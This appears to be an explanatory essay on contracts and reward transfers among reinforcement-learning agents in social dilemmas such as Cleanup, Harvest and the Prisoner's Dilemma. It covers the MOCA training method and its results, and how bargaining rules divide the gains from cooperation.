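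Geffner and colleagues prove that, with a small enough cap, this procedure can support every welfare-maximising division of reward that leaves all players better off than in some equilibrium of the original game, excluding certain degenerate equilibria. They do not prove that players will reach such a division, and they acknowledge that the procedure may create new inefficient equilibria. The details of the procedure matter a good deal, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models.

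### Rewards that agents learn to give

An agent can also learn what to pay others and for which actions, as in Yang and colleagues (2020). Willis and colleagues describe the paying agent as optimising its transfers to shape what the others learn, which increases its own reward. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that pays 1.1 each time the other cooperates can teach it to cooperate, since cooperating lowers the other's reward by only 1. The other's cooperation raises the payer's reward by 2, which leaves a gain of 0.9 after the payment. If both agents learn to pay this much, both cooperate and the payments cancel.

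Paying another agent to cooperate can lead to the same behaviour as a contract, but without any agreement between the agents. The recipient cannot refuse the payments or bargain over them, and the payer does best by paying the least that will keep the recipient cooperating. Unless something else commits the payer to keep paying, it can also stop once the recipient has learned to cooperate, and benefit until the recipient learns to defect again.

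### Sharing a fixed proportion of reward

The proposal of Willis and colleagues, in which agents commit to hand over fixed proportions of their future rewards, does not require anyone to specify a payment for each action. It does require a choice of proportion. Suppose that two agents in the original Prisoner's Dilemma each keep a share s of their reward and give the rest to the other. Defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so after the transfers its reward changes by

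s × 1 − (1 − s) × 2 = 3s − 2

This is negative if s is below 2/3, so the agents have to give away more than a third of their rewards. If they keep 60%, the rewards become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Willis and colleagues use the highest share that agents can keep to measure how hard a dilemma is to resolve. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other agent 3 by cooperating, so the highest share is 3/4. This dilemma is easier to resolve because cooperation does the other agent more good.

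With more than two agents, the share of its reward that each agent can keep may depend on who receives its transfers. In one three-player game, cooperating provides a benefit of 3 that the other two players share equally. In another, the whole benefit goes to the next player in a circle. If agents divide their transfers equally, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards in either game. But in the circular game, each agent needs to influence only the one whose cooperation benefits it, so it can give that agent a quarter of its reward, give the other nothing, and keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements with a linear program that maximises the smallest share any agent keeps, subject to cooperation being every agent's best choice in all cases.

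The same calculation applies to the earlier Cleanup example, in which an agent that cleans loses one apple and each of the other four agents gains one. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its rewards and divides the rest equally among the others, the cleaner loses s of an apple from its own harvest and receives 1 − s of an apple from theirs. It gains from cleaning only if s is below 1/2. Nobody has to record who cleaned, because the transfers depend only on rewards. But the agents have to give away more than half of everything they earn, including rewards unrelated to the river.

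### Binding commitments to act

Agents can also bind one another's actions without changing rewards. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) developed such action contracts in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. At each step, an agent can name a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action it will take in return. If two agents make matching offers, the environment lets them take only the agreed actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each could offer to cooperate in return for the other's cooperation. Both would then have to cooperate, and each would get −1 without either paying the other.

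Hughes, Anthony and colleagues study games that are zero-sum, or equivalent to zero-sum games, so no contract can raise total reward. But two agents may still gain at the expense of a third. If the third agent's policy leaves the other two in a social dilemma with each other, the researchers call this an alliance dilemma. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and checked 11 fixed policies for the third player. In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies created such a dilemma for the other two.

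The main experiments used a game in which each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Whoever ends up with the most chips of any colour wins, and tied winners share a reward of 1. If everyone discards, all three get 1/3. If two players exchange chips, they can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But each of the two would rather receive a chip and then discard its own.

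In ten training runs with different random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learners quickly learned to discard everything. The researchers then replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves. The copied learner began to give away chips, and it tied with the program for first place. So the agents could learn to exchange with a reliable partner, but they did not become reliable towards each other.

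Two agents that could sign contracts formed an alliance and consistently tied for first place against a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed to form pairs, and their individual rewards fluctuated during training. They signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips as training went on. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts to give chips also tended to collect more chips. Contracts did not raise welfare, which was always 1. They helped the two agents in the alliance, but the excluded agent's reward fell from 1/3 to 0.

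Hughes, Anthony and colleagues also tried contracts that agents could break for a penalty of 1. Untrained agents acted at random, so they often broke their contracts and learned not to sign any. To counter this, the researchers made agents sometimes propose random contracts during training. Two-player alliances then formed, but the agents gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

### Would any agent sign up to clean?

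Christoffersen and colleagues object that no agent would consent to a binding contract to clean in Cleanup. Without payments, an agent signs only if it expects to be better off under the original rewards, and cleaning gives no reward. They are right when only one agent commits. In the five-agent illustration, the agent that signs ends up one apple worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that binds itself to cooperate while the other remains free gets −3 instead of −2.

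The objection fails if the contract binds enough agents. Suppose all five agree to clean once each, and each cleaning has the same effect. Every agent loses one apple by cleaning and gains four from the others' cleaning, so a selfish agent would sign. The two-agent contracts of Hughes, Anthony and colleagues would not be enough here, because each signer would lose one apple and gain only one.

Taking turns is also wasteful if agents have to walk back and forth between the orchard and the river. It may be better for one agent to do all the cleaning, but that agent will want something in return. The other four could pay it 0.5 each, the same amount as in the earlier transfer contract, but they would pay when the contract is signed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 could bind itself to cooperate for a payment of 1.5 from agent 2, which remains free to defect. Each gets −1.5, which is better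 than the −2 each would get without an agreement but worse than if both cooperated. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm, Coco-Q, that combines binding contracts with side payments. It reached welfare-maximising outcomes in a range of two-player grid games.

The payment in such a contract only has to persuade the cleaner to sign, since the commitment ensures the cleaning. A single transfer at signing is enough, and nobody has to count clean squares. Christoffersen and colleagues see an advantage in paying for each square instead, because the agent can then learn from the payments how to clean, and the designer does not have to program a "clean trash" policy for the contract to impose. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues accept that contracts over single actions are probably too fine-grained for grid games. They suggest contracts over more abstract features of the state,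 or letting allies hand over control to a central agent.

### Obligations that block actions

A more recent method can bind agents over many steps. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a contract is a list of obligations, one for each agent, that together guarantee a shared safety rule. The obligations are formulas in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". Each agent has a shield that blocks any action the agent's obligation rules out, during and after training.

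In the basic example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is for both to choose 1. Suppose the team does best if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0 and the team misses its best outcome. But if agent 2 is obliged always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. Since each agent's permissions can depend on the others' obligations, they verify the whole list together before using it.

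In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that obliged both agents always to cooperate would give each of them −1. In this method, a bandit algorithm selects among the verified contracts to maximise the team's total reward, without any negotiation between the agents. Such an algorithm tries out a fixed set of options and comes to favour those that yield the highest reward. An agent could not veto the best contract for the team, even if that contract left it worse off than having no contract.

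## Fixed-form contracts, in which agents choose a number

Adalat and colleagues give their bandit algorithm a list of contracts to choose from. Researchers who train agents to negotiate transfer contracts also limit the choice, often to a single number. The designer decides which events trigger a payment, who pays whom, and how large the payment may be. One agent picks a number within the allowed range, and the others accept or reject it. This is a fixed-form contract, and the number is its contract parameter. The symbol θ, which earlier stood for a whole contract, can now stand for this number because the designer has fixed the rest of the contract.

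### Why only one number

The welfare theorem relies on contracts with a separate payment for every combination of state and joint action. The earlier example of five agents and a river of 20 squares has about 34 billion combinations, so no agent could propose such a contract by choosing the payments one at a time.

Agents also get little practice at negotiating. In Cleanup, an agent moves at every step but negotiates only once per episode. If training lasts 10 million steps and an episode lasts 1,000, the agent negotiates only 10,000 times. Suppose a contract has ten open numbers and works only if each falls in the best third of its range. A random proposal would then work about once in 59,000 attempts, so the agents would probably finish training without seeing a good contract. With one open number, a random proposal would work one time in three.

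### Five games and their contracts

For the experiments in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote a different form for each of five games:

| Game | Payment | Range of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with n agents | An agent that defects pays θ, split equally among the others | 0 to n |
| Public goods | An agent that invests a fraction a of its budget pays θ(1 − a), split equally among the others | 0 to 1.2 |
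| Harvest | An agent that picks an apple where apples are scarce pays θ, split equally among the others | 0 to 10 |
| Cleanup | An agent that removes a piece of waste receives θ, which the others pay in equal parts | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | The ambulance pays each car θ for every unit of distance that the car is behind it when it reaches the merge | 0 to 100 |

Each form contains much knowledge about its game. The Harvest contract, for example, counts an apple as scarce if it has fewer than four others within a radius of 5. A selfish agent does not have to work out that picking such apples harms the group, because any θ above 1 takes away more reward than the apple gives. The published code for the experiments, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has a hand-written contract for each of the three games in which agents move around. Using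 the method in a new game would require writing another.

A simple condition can also be wrong in particular cases. Under the growth rule of Hughes and colleagues, only apples within two cells help a new one to grow. An apple with four others at a distance of four cells would not count as scarce under the contract, so an agent could pick it without penalty, although nothing would grow back in its place. Near the end of an episode, there is no time left for new apples to grow, so the group would do best to pick every apple within reach, but a θ above 1 still deters agents from picking the scarce ones.

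In Cleanup, the payment is capped at 0.2 per piece of waste, so an agent has to remove at least five pieces to earn as much as it would from one apple. With eight agents, each of the other seven pays less than 0.03 per piece. At the maximum payment, an agent that can remove a piece on every step earns more by cleaning if it would otherwise pick fewer than one apple every five steps.

Emergency Merge is a traffic game in which an ambulance is stuck behind a group of cars on the way to a merge. Until a vehicle passes the end of the road segment, every step costs it reward: 1 for a car and 100 for the ambulance, which can drive four times as fast. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the agents cannot reach the highest welfare here through a Pareto improvement, because the cars lose time by giving way. The ambulance has to compensate them. If θ is 1 and seven cars each end up 5 units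 behind, it pays them 35 in total, which is worthwhile even if it saves only one step. (A car that is still ahead when the ambulance reaches the merge pays the ambulance at the same rate.)

A higher θ is not always better in this game. The subsidy is for distance, so a car gains by dropping back one more unit whenever this delays it by fewer than θ steps, even if the ambulance already has a clear road. With a θ of 50, cars might stay much further back than necessary.

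### When the range is too narrow

The Prisoner's Dilemma contract shows how much the designer's choice of range can matter. In the version with n agents, each agent gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If some cooperate and others defect, the cooperators get 0 and the defectors get n + 1. With two agents, any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant, as in the version with negative rewards.

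With four agents and a fine of 2, full cooperation is an equilibrium, because a lone defector would get 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 4. But three agents defecting while one cooperates is also an equilibrium. Each defector gets 5, pays 2, and receives 2/3 from each of the other two defectors, for a total of about 4.3. A defector that switched to cooperating would get only 4/3, all from fines. The cooperator receives 2 in fines and would get 1 if it defected too.

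A fine above 5 would remove this second equilibrium by making cooperation dominant, but the range stops at 4. With n agents, where n is at least three, the fine would have to exceed n + 1, but the largest allowed is n. The loss of welfare is small, since three defectors and one cooperator get 15 in total, and four cooperators get 16. With eight agents, the totals are 63 and 64. High welfare in this game is therefore weak evidence that every agent has learned to cooperate.

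### A charge for investing too little

In the public goods game, each of N agents chooses how much to invest, from 0 to 1. The investments grow by 20%, and all the agents share the result equally. If agent i invests aᵢ, its reward is

Rᵢ = (1.2/N)(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) − aᵢ

If every agent invests 1, each gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. But an agent that invests 1 gets back only 1.2/N of its own investment, which is 0.3 with four agents, and the rest goes to the others. Each agent therefore does best to invest nothing, and all of them gain 0.

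The contract charges each agent θ(1 − aᵢ) and splits the charge equally among the others. The agent also receives a share of what the others pay, but this doesn't depend on its own investment. If it raises its investment from 0 to 1, its reward changes by

1.2/N − 1 + θ

so full investment is the better choice whenever θ is above 1 − 1.2/N. With four agents, the threshold is 0.7. If θ is 0.8, an agent that invests 1 gets back 0.3 and avoids a charge of 0.8, for a net gain of 0.1. If θ is 0.6, it has a net loss of 0.1. Since the reward is linear in the investment, an agent never does best by investing a little more than before. It should invest everything above the threshold and nothing below it.

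| Agents | Return on investing 1 | Threshold for θ | Part of the range above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 42% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 29% |

The threshold rises with the number of agents because each gets back less of what it invests. It never reaches 1, so the range always contains contracts that work.

The agents have no reason to disagree about θ in this game. Above the threshold, everyone invests fully, nobody pays a charge, and each agent gets 0.2. Below it, nobody invests, the charges cancel out, and each agent gets 0. In Cleanup and Emergency Merge, by contrast, a contract that works involves real payments, so θ also affects how the agents divide the gain.

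### Why agents misjudge contracts early in training

Negotiation and play together form an ordinary Markov game, so a designer can train the agents on the whole game with a standard algorithm. Christoffersen and colleagues call this vanilla contracting. Its problem is that a contract is worth signing only if agents act well under it, and they don't at the start of training.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup proposes a payment of 0.15 in one of the first episodes, and the others accept. The agents are still moving almost at random, so hardly anyone cleans and few apples grow. The proposer gets no more than it would without a contract. If this happens several times, the proposer learns to propose something else, and the others may learn to reject the offer. The agents then get less practice under a payment of 0.15 and may never learn that cleaning would have been worthwhile.

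An agent's policy takes θ as an input, so practice with θ = 0.14 also helps when θ = 0.15. But this does not solve the problem if the agents abandon all the useful payments early. Christoffersen and colleagues think unreliable early estimates of this kind are one reason vanilla contracting does poorly in the more complex games.

### Learning to play before learning to negotiate

Their solution is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which first trains agents to play and then to negotiate. The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to pursue many goals. In MOCA, each contract gives the agents a different set of rewards.

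For the first nine tenths of the episodes, the algorithm draws a contract θ at random, puts it in force, and trains the agents to play under it, without any proposals or votes. Because agents cannot avoid contracts that look bad, they practise under the whole range. By the end, they have a policy for every θ and an estimate of each agent's expected return under it, Vᵢ(s₀, θ).

**Negotiation.** The algorithm then freezes the agents' policies for playing the game. For the remaining tenth, the proposer picks a contract, the others accept or reject it, and the agents play an episode with their frozen policies. Rewards now change only how the agents propose and vote. This keeps each contract's value stable, so an agent that tries the same contract repeatedly gets consistent results.

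MOCA also makes it easier for a proposal to pass during training by counting the votes of only two agents other than the proposer. With eight agents that each accept half the time, one proposal in four passes instead of one in 128, so the agents are much less likely to drift into rejecting everything. But the other five voters temporarily lose their veto, so a contract that harms only one agent can pass in up to five episodes out of seven, even if that agent always rejects it.

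MOCA does not guarantee that agents judge contracts correctly. If they still haven't learned to clean under a payment of 0.15 when the algorithm freezes their play, they will treat that contract as useless for the rest of training. Christoffersen and colleagues call their split of the episodes into nine tenths and one tenth arbitrary, and agents might need longer to learn to play a harder game.

The Algorithmic Alignment Lab's published code also includes a solver that can choose the number. It uses the agents' frozen value estimates to find the contract with the highest total value among those that all the agents would accept. This avoids having to train agents to propose contracts, but the proposer no longer chooses the contract that is best for itself.

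### Results in the five games

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in all five games, with five independent training runs for each setting. They compared MOCA and vanilla contracting with three alternatives:

- **Separate training**, in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward.
- **Joint training**, in which a single controller learns to choose everyone's actions so as to maximise welfare.
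- **Gifting**, with gifts at every step of up to the largest payment that the contract allows. In Emergency Merge, the researchers lowered this limit to 10 per step because gifting then worked better.

The versions of Harvest and Cleanup were simpler than those of Hughes and colleagues. Each agent received a short list of facts instead of an image of the surrounding grid. These facts included its own position, the position of the nearest apple and the total number of apples. In Harvest, agents had no punishment beam, so they could not protect the apples by removing one another from play.

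In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using contracts reached the best joint outcome in groups of 2, 4 and 8, as far as can be read from a plot of welfare. Agents that trained separately or could give gifts ended up near the equilibrium of the original game. With eight agents, that equilibrium has a welfare of 8, compared with 64 for full cooperation.

In public goods, both kinds of contracting did far better than separate training and gifting. MOCA did worse than joint training, especially with more agents, but vanilla contracting did not. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this is because the best behaviour, investing everything, is so easy to find that agents soon learn it under some contracts. Vanilla contracting can then concentrate on those contracts, while MOCA keeps drawing contracts at random. If it draws evenly from the whole range, 71% of the contracts that eight agents train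 under are below the threshold, where the best response is to invest nothing.

MOCA's results in Harvest and Cleanup justify its extra complexity. With 4 and 8 agents, MOCA achieved at least as much welfare as joint training, and often far more, while vanilla contracting did worse. In Emergency Merge, MOCA, vanilla contracting and joint training performed similarly, and both kinds of contracting did significantly better than separate training.

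In the more complex games, the exceptions occurred with two agents. In two-agent Harvest, separate training did about as well as MOCA, so the contract made little difference. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that the grid is wide enough for two agents to stay out of each other's way, so the game is only a mild dilemma. In two-agent Cleanup, joint training did about as well as MOCA, but separate training did not.

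The number of negotiations may also help explain why vanilla contracting did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and Emergency Merge but badly in Harvest and Cleanup. The agents played each of the first two games a million times. For the other three, which involve movement, Christoffersen and colleagues give the length of training as 10 million steps in one place and 5 million in another. Emergency Merge lasts at most 200 steps, so the agents had at least 25,000 chances to negotiate. Harvest and Cleanup have 1,000 steps per episode, so the agents had only 5,000 to 10,000 chances in each.

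In these experiments, selfish agents with a contract achieved higher welfare than a controller trained to maximise welfare directly. A perfect controller would do at least as well as any contract, but this one had to learn, and the number of joint actions it had to consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with two actions each have 256 joint actions. The comparison shows that the contracting agents learned more effectively than the controller, but it doesn't show how close they came to the best possible outcome.

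The contracts also gave agents information that the alternatives did not. In Harvest, agents could learn from the fine which apples to leave alone, and in Cleanup the payment rewarded them immediately for each piece of waste they cleaned. Some of the improvement probably came from these well-designed rewards rather than from the agents' freedom to agree on them. Imposing a good fixed θ without negotiation would have separated the two effects, but none of the alternatives did this. In the public goods game, for example, a designer who set θ to 1 would get full investment from any number of selfish agents, provided they learned to respond correctly.

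### Rich enough to help, small enough to learn

Christoffersen and colleagues consider it undesirable for a designer to balance by hand how rich a contract space is against how easy it is to learn, because the cause of inefficiency may be much harder to see in other settings than in these games.

A designer could avoid some of this work by using a form that makes sense in any game, such as the reward sharing described earlier. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, each agent keeps a share s of its reward, and the lowest useful value of s is 1/n. At that value, every agent receives an equal part of the group's total reward, so each prefers whatever raises the total. The range from 1/n to 1 therefore always contains a value that resolves the dilemma, even if the designer doesn't know which actions cause it.

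But good values can be rare. In the public goods game, if agents divide what they give away equally, investing 1 changes an agent's reward by

s(1.2/N − 1) + (1 − s)(1.2/N) = 1.2/N − s

so s has to be below 1.2/N. The following table compares this with the charge for investing too little:

| Agents | Charges that work | Part of the range | Shares that work | Part of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
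| 2 | Above 0.4 | 67% | Below 0.6 | 20% |
| 4 | Above 0.7 | 42% | Below 0.3 | 7% |
| 8 | Above 0.85 | 29% | Below 0.15 | 3% |

Agents choose only one number in both contracts, but with eight agents a random charge is about ten times as likely to work as a random share. The share also gives agents a less precise signal. In Cleanup, a cleaner with a share would receive nothing until others picked apples, while a payment per piece of waste arrives immediately.

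Letting each agent set a separate share of its reward for every other agent, instead of one common share, can help when agents affect one another unequally. In the circular three-player game from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, for example, separate shares let agents keep more of their rewards. The best separate shares never require agents to give away more than a common share would, because agents can still set all the shares equal. But in the symmetrical version of the game, separate shares make no difference.

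With n agents, there are n(n − 1) separate shares, which is 6 for three agents and 56 for eight. Willis and colleagues can calculate the best values because they know all the payoffs in advance. Learning agents would have to find them by negotiating, and in a symmetrical game this would gain them nothing. A sensible designer might therefore start with one number and add another only for a specific reason, such as one agent being much closer to the river than the rest.

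### Learning more of the contract

Christoffersen and colleagues propose having an algorithm learn which aspects of the state are useful for contracting. In Harvest, it might learn from experience that payments should depend on the number of nearby apples, so a designer would not have to specify this. The contract space could then stay small even in a game that nobody understands well.

Recent methods automate other parts of the design. In most of them, a principal (a party that pays others to work for it) chooses the terms. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) describes a principal that learns what to offer while the agents learn how to act. The payment is always a linear function of an agent's reward, so the designer fixes the form of the contract and the principal adjusts only the terms.

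*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents a method for choosing both the payments and the agents to recruit. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the designs already tried and uses it to pick a promising one to try next. The method also estimates the probability that a design is feasible, since many possible contracts would fail to attract agents or to motivate them.

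This kind of search can take a lot of computation because evaluating a design means training a group of agents under it. If a training run takes 10 million steps, testing 50 designs takes 500 million. MOCA covers the whole range of θ in one training run because the same agents train under every value, but someone must first decide what θ means.

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) goes further towards learning a whole payment schedule. The principal sees an outcome but not the actions that led to it, and promises each agent a payment for each possible outcome. In an example with two agents and three outcomes, the principal sets six payments. The method evaluates a schedule by the equilibrium the agents would reach under it. However, the agents play a one-shot game, and the possible outcomes are specified in advance. In Harvest, someone would still have to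 decide that "picked a scarce apple" should count as an outcome. Agents built on language models can write such conditions themselves. For example, in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, each agent proposes a contract and the group chooses one by approval voting.

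## Bargaining over the number and dividing the gain

In Cleanup, the contract parameter has to be large enough that an agent will clean, but it also determines how the benefit is split between the cleaner and the agents that eat the apples.

### One payment, two jobs

In an invented example with two agents, an eater and a cleaner, cleaning the river once is worth 10 to the eater and costs the cleaner 3. Without a contract nobody cleans, and both agents get 0. If the eater pays p for the cleaning, the eater gains 10 − p and the cleaner gains p − 3.

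The cleaner would lose by cleaning if the payment were below 3, and the eater would prefer a dirty river if it were above 10. Both accept any payment from 3 to 10, assuming that an agent with nothing to gain or lose accepts the deal. Welfare is 7 throughout this range, so a researcher who measures only welfare cannot tell a payment of 3 from a payment of 10.

The two jobs can also conflict. Suppose a second cleaning would cost the cleaner 6 and be worth only 4 to the eater. At 5 per cleaning, the cleaner stops after the first, and the total gain is 7. At 6.5 per cleaning, it cleans twice and gains 13 − 9 = 4, while the eater gains 14 − 13 = 1, so the total gain falls by 2. A separate payment at signing, which the welfare theorem allows, solves this problem. If the eater pays 1.5 at signing and 5 per cleaning, the cleaner cleans once and each agent gains 3.5, which a contract with a single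 open number cannot achieve.

### A single final offer

In the model of Haupt and colleagues, one agent proposes a contract and nobody can make a counter-offer. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* calls this a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is more accurate than "bargaining", the term used in later papers. For instance, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) write in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the agents in that model and related work "just bargain over the parameter of a fixed contract".

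With only one cleaning available, an eater that makes the final offer pays 3 and keeps the whole gain of 7. If the cleaner makes the final offer, the eater pays 10 and the cleaner keeps the 7. In either case, the veto guarantees the other agent only its outside option of 0.

Letting the same agent propose again after a rejection does not give the others more power. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* proves that the outcome is still efficient in this case. The cleaner could turn down 3 in the hope of a better offer, but the eater has no reason to make one, and the cleaner can never make its own.

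Learning agents will probably divide the gain a little more evenly, because they misjudge what contracts are worth. If the cleaner's estimate of its own gain is off by up to 1 in either direction, it would reject an offer of 3 about half the time, leaving the eater with 3.5 on average. It would always accept an offer of 4, which would leave the eater with 6.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950) asked what division two agents should reach if neither has the last word. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, list the four conditions that Nash imposed:

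- No other available outcome is better for both agents.
- Rescaling an agent's rewards does not change the outcome.
- If the agents' situations are symmetrical, they get equal amounts.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the example, that means maximising

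(10 − p)(p − 3)

which gives p = 6.5 and a gain of 3.5 for each agent. The product is 12.25 there, compared with 10 at a payment of 5.

The outside options matter as much as the gains. If the cleaner could earn 2 by picking apples instead of signing, it would need a payment of at least 5 to sign, and the solution would rise to 7.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to specify each agent's outside option but usually leave it implicit. In a Markov game, this option depends on how the agents play without a contract, so bargaining can reward aggression. If the cleaner would use the time-out beam on the eater whenever they had no contract, and this would cost the eater 4, the payment could rise to 8.5 with no improvement in the cleaning.

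### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's rule specifies an outcome but not how agents would reach it. Rubinstein (1982) gave a procedure in which two agents take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each round of delay shrinks the remaining gain by a discount factor δ.

Let x be the gain that the proposer keeps. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, when it can keep x, which is worth δx now. The current proposer has to offer at least δx and has no reason to offer more. With a total gain of 7 and δ = 0.9,

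x = 7 − 0.9x, so x = 7/1.9 ≈ 3.68

If the eater starts, it keeps 3.68 and pays about 6.32. If the cleaner starts, the payment is about 6.68. The agents agree in the first round, so they lose nothing to delay, but the possibility of a counter-offer moves the payment from 3 or 10 to near the midpoint between them.

The first proposer's share of the gain is 1/(1 + δ), which approaches one half as the agents become more patient. An agent gets less if it is less patient than the other. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the general formula, in which a proposer with discount factor δ₁ keeps a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) against a responder with discount factor δ₂. If the eater's factor is 0.9 and the cleaner's is 0.8, the payment is 5 when the eater proposes first and 5.5 when the cleaner does. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites some empirical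 evidence that patience helps, an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

For agents in a Markov game, patience depends on how long they wait between offers. With γ = 0.99 and one time step between offers, the payment would be within 0.02 of 6.5. With 100 steps between offers, δ would be about 0.37, and an eater that made the first offer would pay only 4.88.

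A deadline changes the division much more. If there are two rounds and the eater starts, the cleaner makes the last offer and could take all 7, which is worth 6.3 one round earlier, so the eater has to pay 9.3 in the first round. With three rounds, the eater makes the last offer and pays 3.63. Even ten rounds may be too few to remove this effect. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on an alternating-offers game with at most ten turns and a discount factor of 0.99. Its agents divide items without knowing what they are worth to the other side. If they were dividing a known sum, the agent with the last turn would get about 95% of it.

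### When the designer caps the payment

A designer who limits the range of the contract parameter is also taking a side. Suppose that the payment in the example cannot exceed 5:

| How the agents settle the payment | No cap | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The eater makes a final offer | 3 | 3 |
| Alternating offers, the eater starts | 6.32 | 4.80 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 6.50 | 5 |
| Alternating offers, the cleaner starts | 6.68 | 5 |
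| The cleaner makes a final offer | 10 | 5 |

The cap weakens the cleaner even in the alternating-offers game where the eater starts and the payment ends up below the cap. The cleaner could gain at most 2 by making a counter-offer, so the eater needs to give it only 1.8.

A cap below 3 prevents any deal, so the agents lose the whole gain of 7. A cap just above 3 is also risky, because a cleaner that can gain only 0.1 may never learn to clean. The cap of 0.2 per piece of waste in the Cleanup experiments also limited what a cleaner could earn.

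### Fairness or welfare

In the welfare theorem, the proposer maximises total welfare only because it keeps the entire gain. A case where a second cleaning is possible but wasteful shows how this incentive works and how it can fail.

If the cleaner makes the final offer but can set only the price per cleaning, its best price is 7. It then cleans twice and gains 14 − 9 = 5, while the eater gains nothing. Their total gain is 2 less than it could be. With signing payments, the cleaner would ask for 5 at signing and 5 per cleaning, then clean once and gain 7. The eater would still gain nothing, but the total would be as large as possible.

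A designer who finds this unfair might cap the signing payment at 1. The cleaner could then gain at most 4 by cleaning once (1 at signing and a price of 6), so it would go back to cleaning twice for a gain of 5. The cap would lower welfare without helping the eater. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* warns more generally that limiting transfers for the sake of fairness may reduce welfare.

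The same preprint gives an example in which letting two or more agents propose makes wasteful equilibria possible. This can happen if the eater and the cleaner each name a payment at the same moment, with a deal only if the eater offers at least what the cleaner demands. Suppose the eater offers 3 and the cleaner demands 10. The eater could get a deal by offering 10, and the cleaner could get one by demanding 3, but neither would gain from it, so this is an equilibrium in which nobody cleans. It is also an equilibrium for both to name the same payment anywhere from 3 to 10, such as 6.5.

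Two agents can both make proposals without waste, as in Rubinstein's model, where they agree at once. Waste arises when their demands have to match but neither agent can respond to the other. The approval voting of Tewolde and colleagues avoids this problem, although the agents can still vote for different divisions.

There are several ways to share the gain without giving up efficiency:

- **Draw the proposer by lot.** If the eater and the cleaner each have an even chance of making the final offer, the average payment is 6.5. Only one agent proposes in any episode, so the argument for efficiency still applies. The division is fair only over many episodes, and each agent has to learn both roles.
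- **Compute the number.** A program can choose the payment with the largest product of gains. The solver in the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's code maximises the total instead, which gives it no reason to prefer any payment between 3 and 10. Small errors in its value estimates would decide who gets the 7. A solver that used Nash's rule would choose 6.5, but it would depend on accurate estimates of what each agent gets without a contract.
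- **Allow counter-offers.** With two patient agents and no deadline, this leads to a nearly equal division.

The designer can also accept the unequal division. If one company owns all the agents and cares only about their total reward, it doesn't matter which agent collects it. But if the agents work for different owners, an owner whose agent never gets to propose has little reason to take part.

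### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Computing a fair number assumes that everyone agrees on what is fair. In the cleaner's example, several principles give the same payment of 6.5 when there is no cap, but they give different answers when the payment is capped at 5. The Nash solution is then 5, as is the egalitarian solution, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is 7 for the eater and 2 for the cleaner, so the payment is about 4.56. The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain, which is the same for every payment from 3 to 5, so it doesn't select one. If the eater insists on 4.56 and the cleaner on 5, they sign no contract and lose the total gain of 7, although their demands differ by only 0.44.

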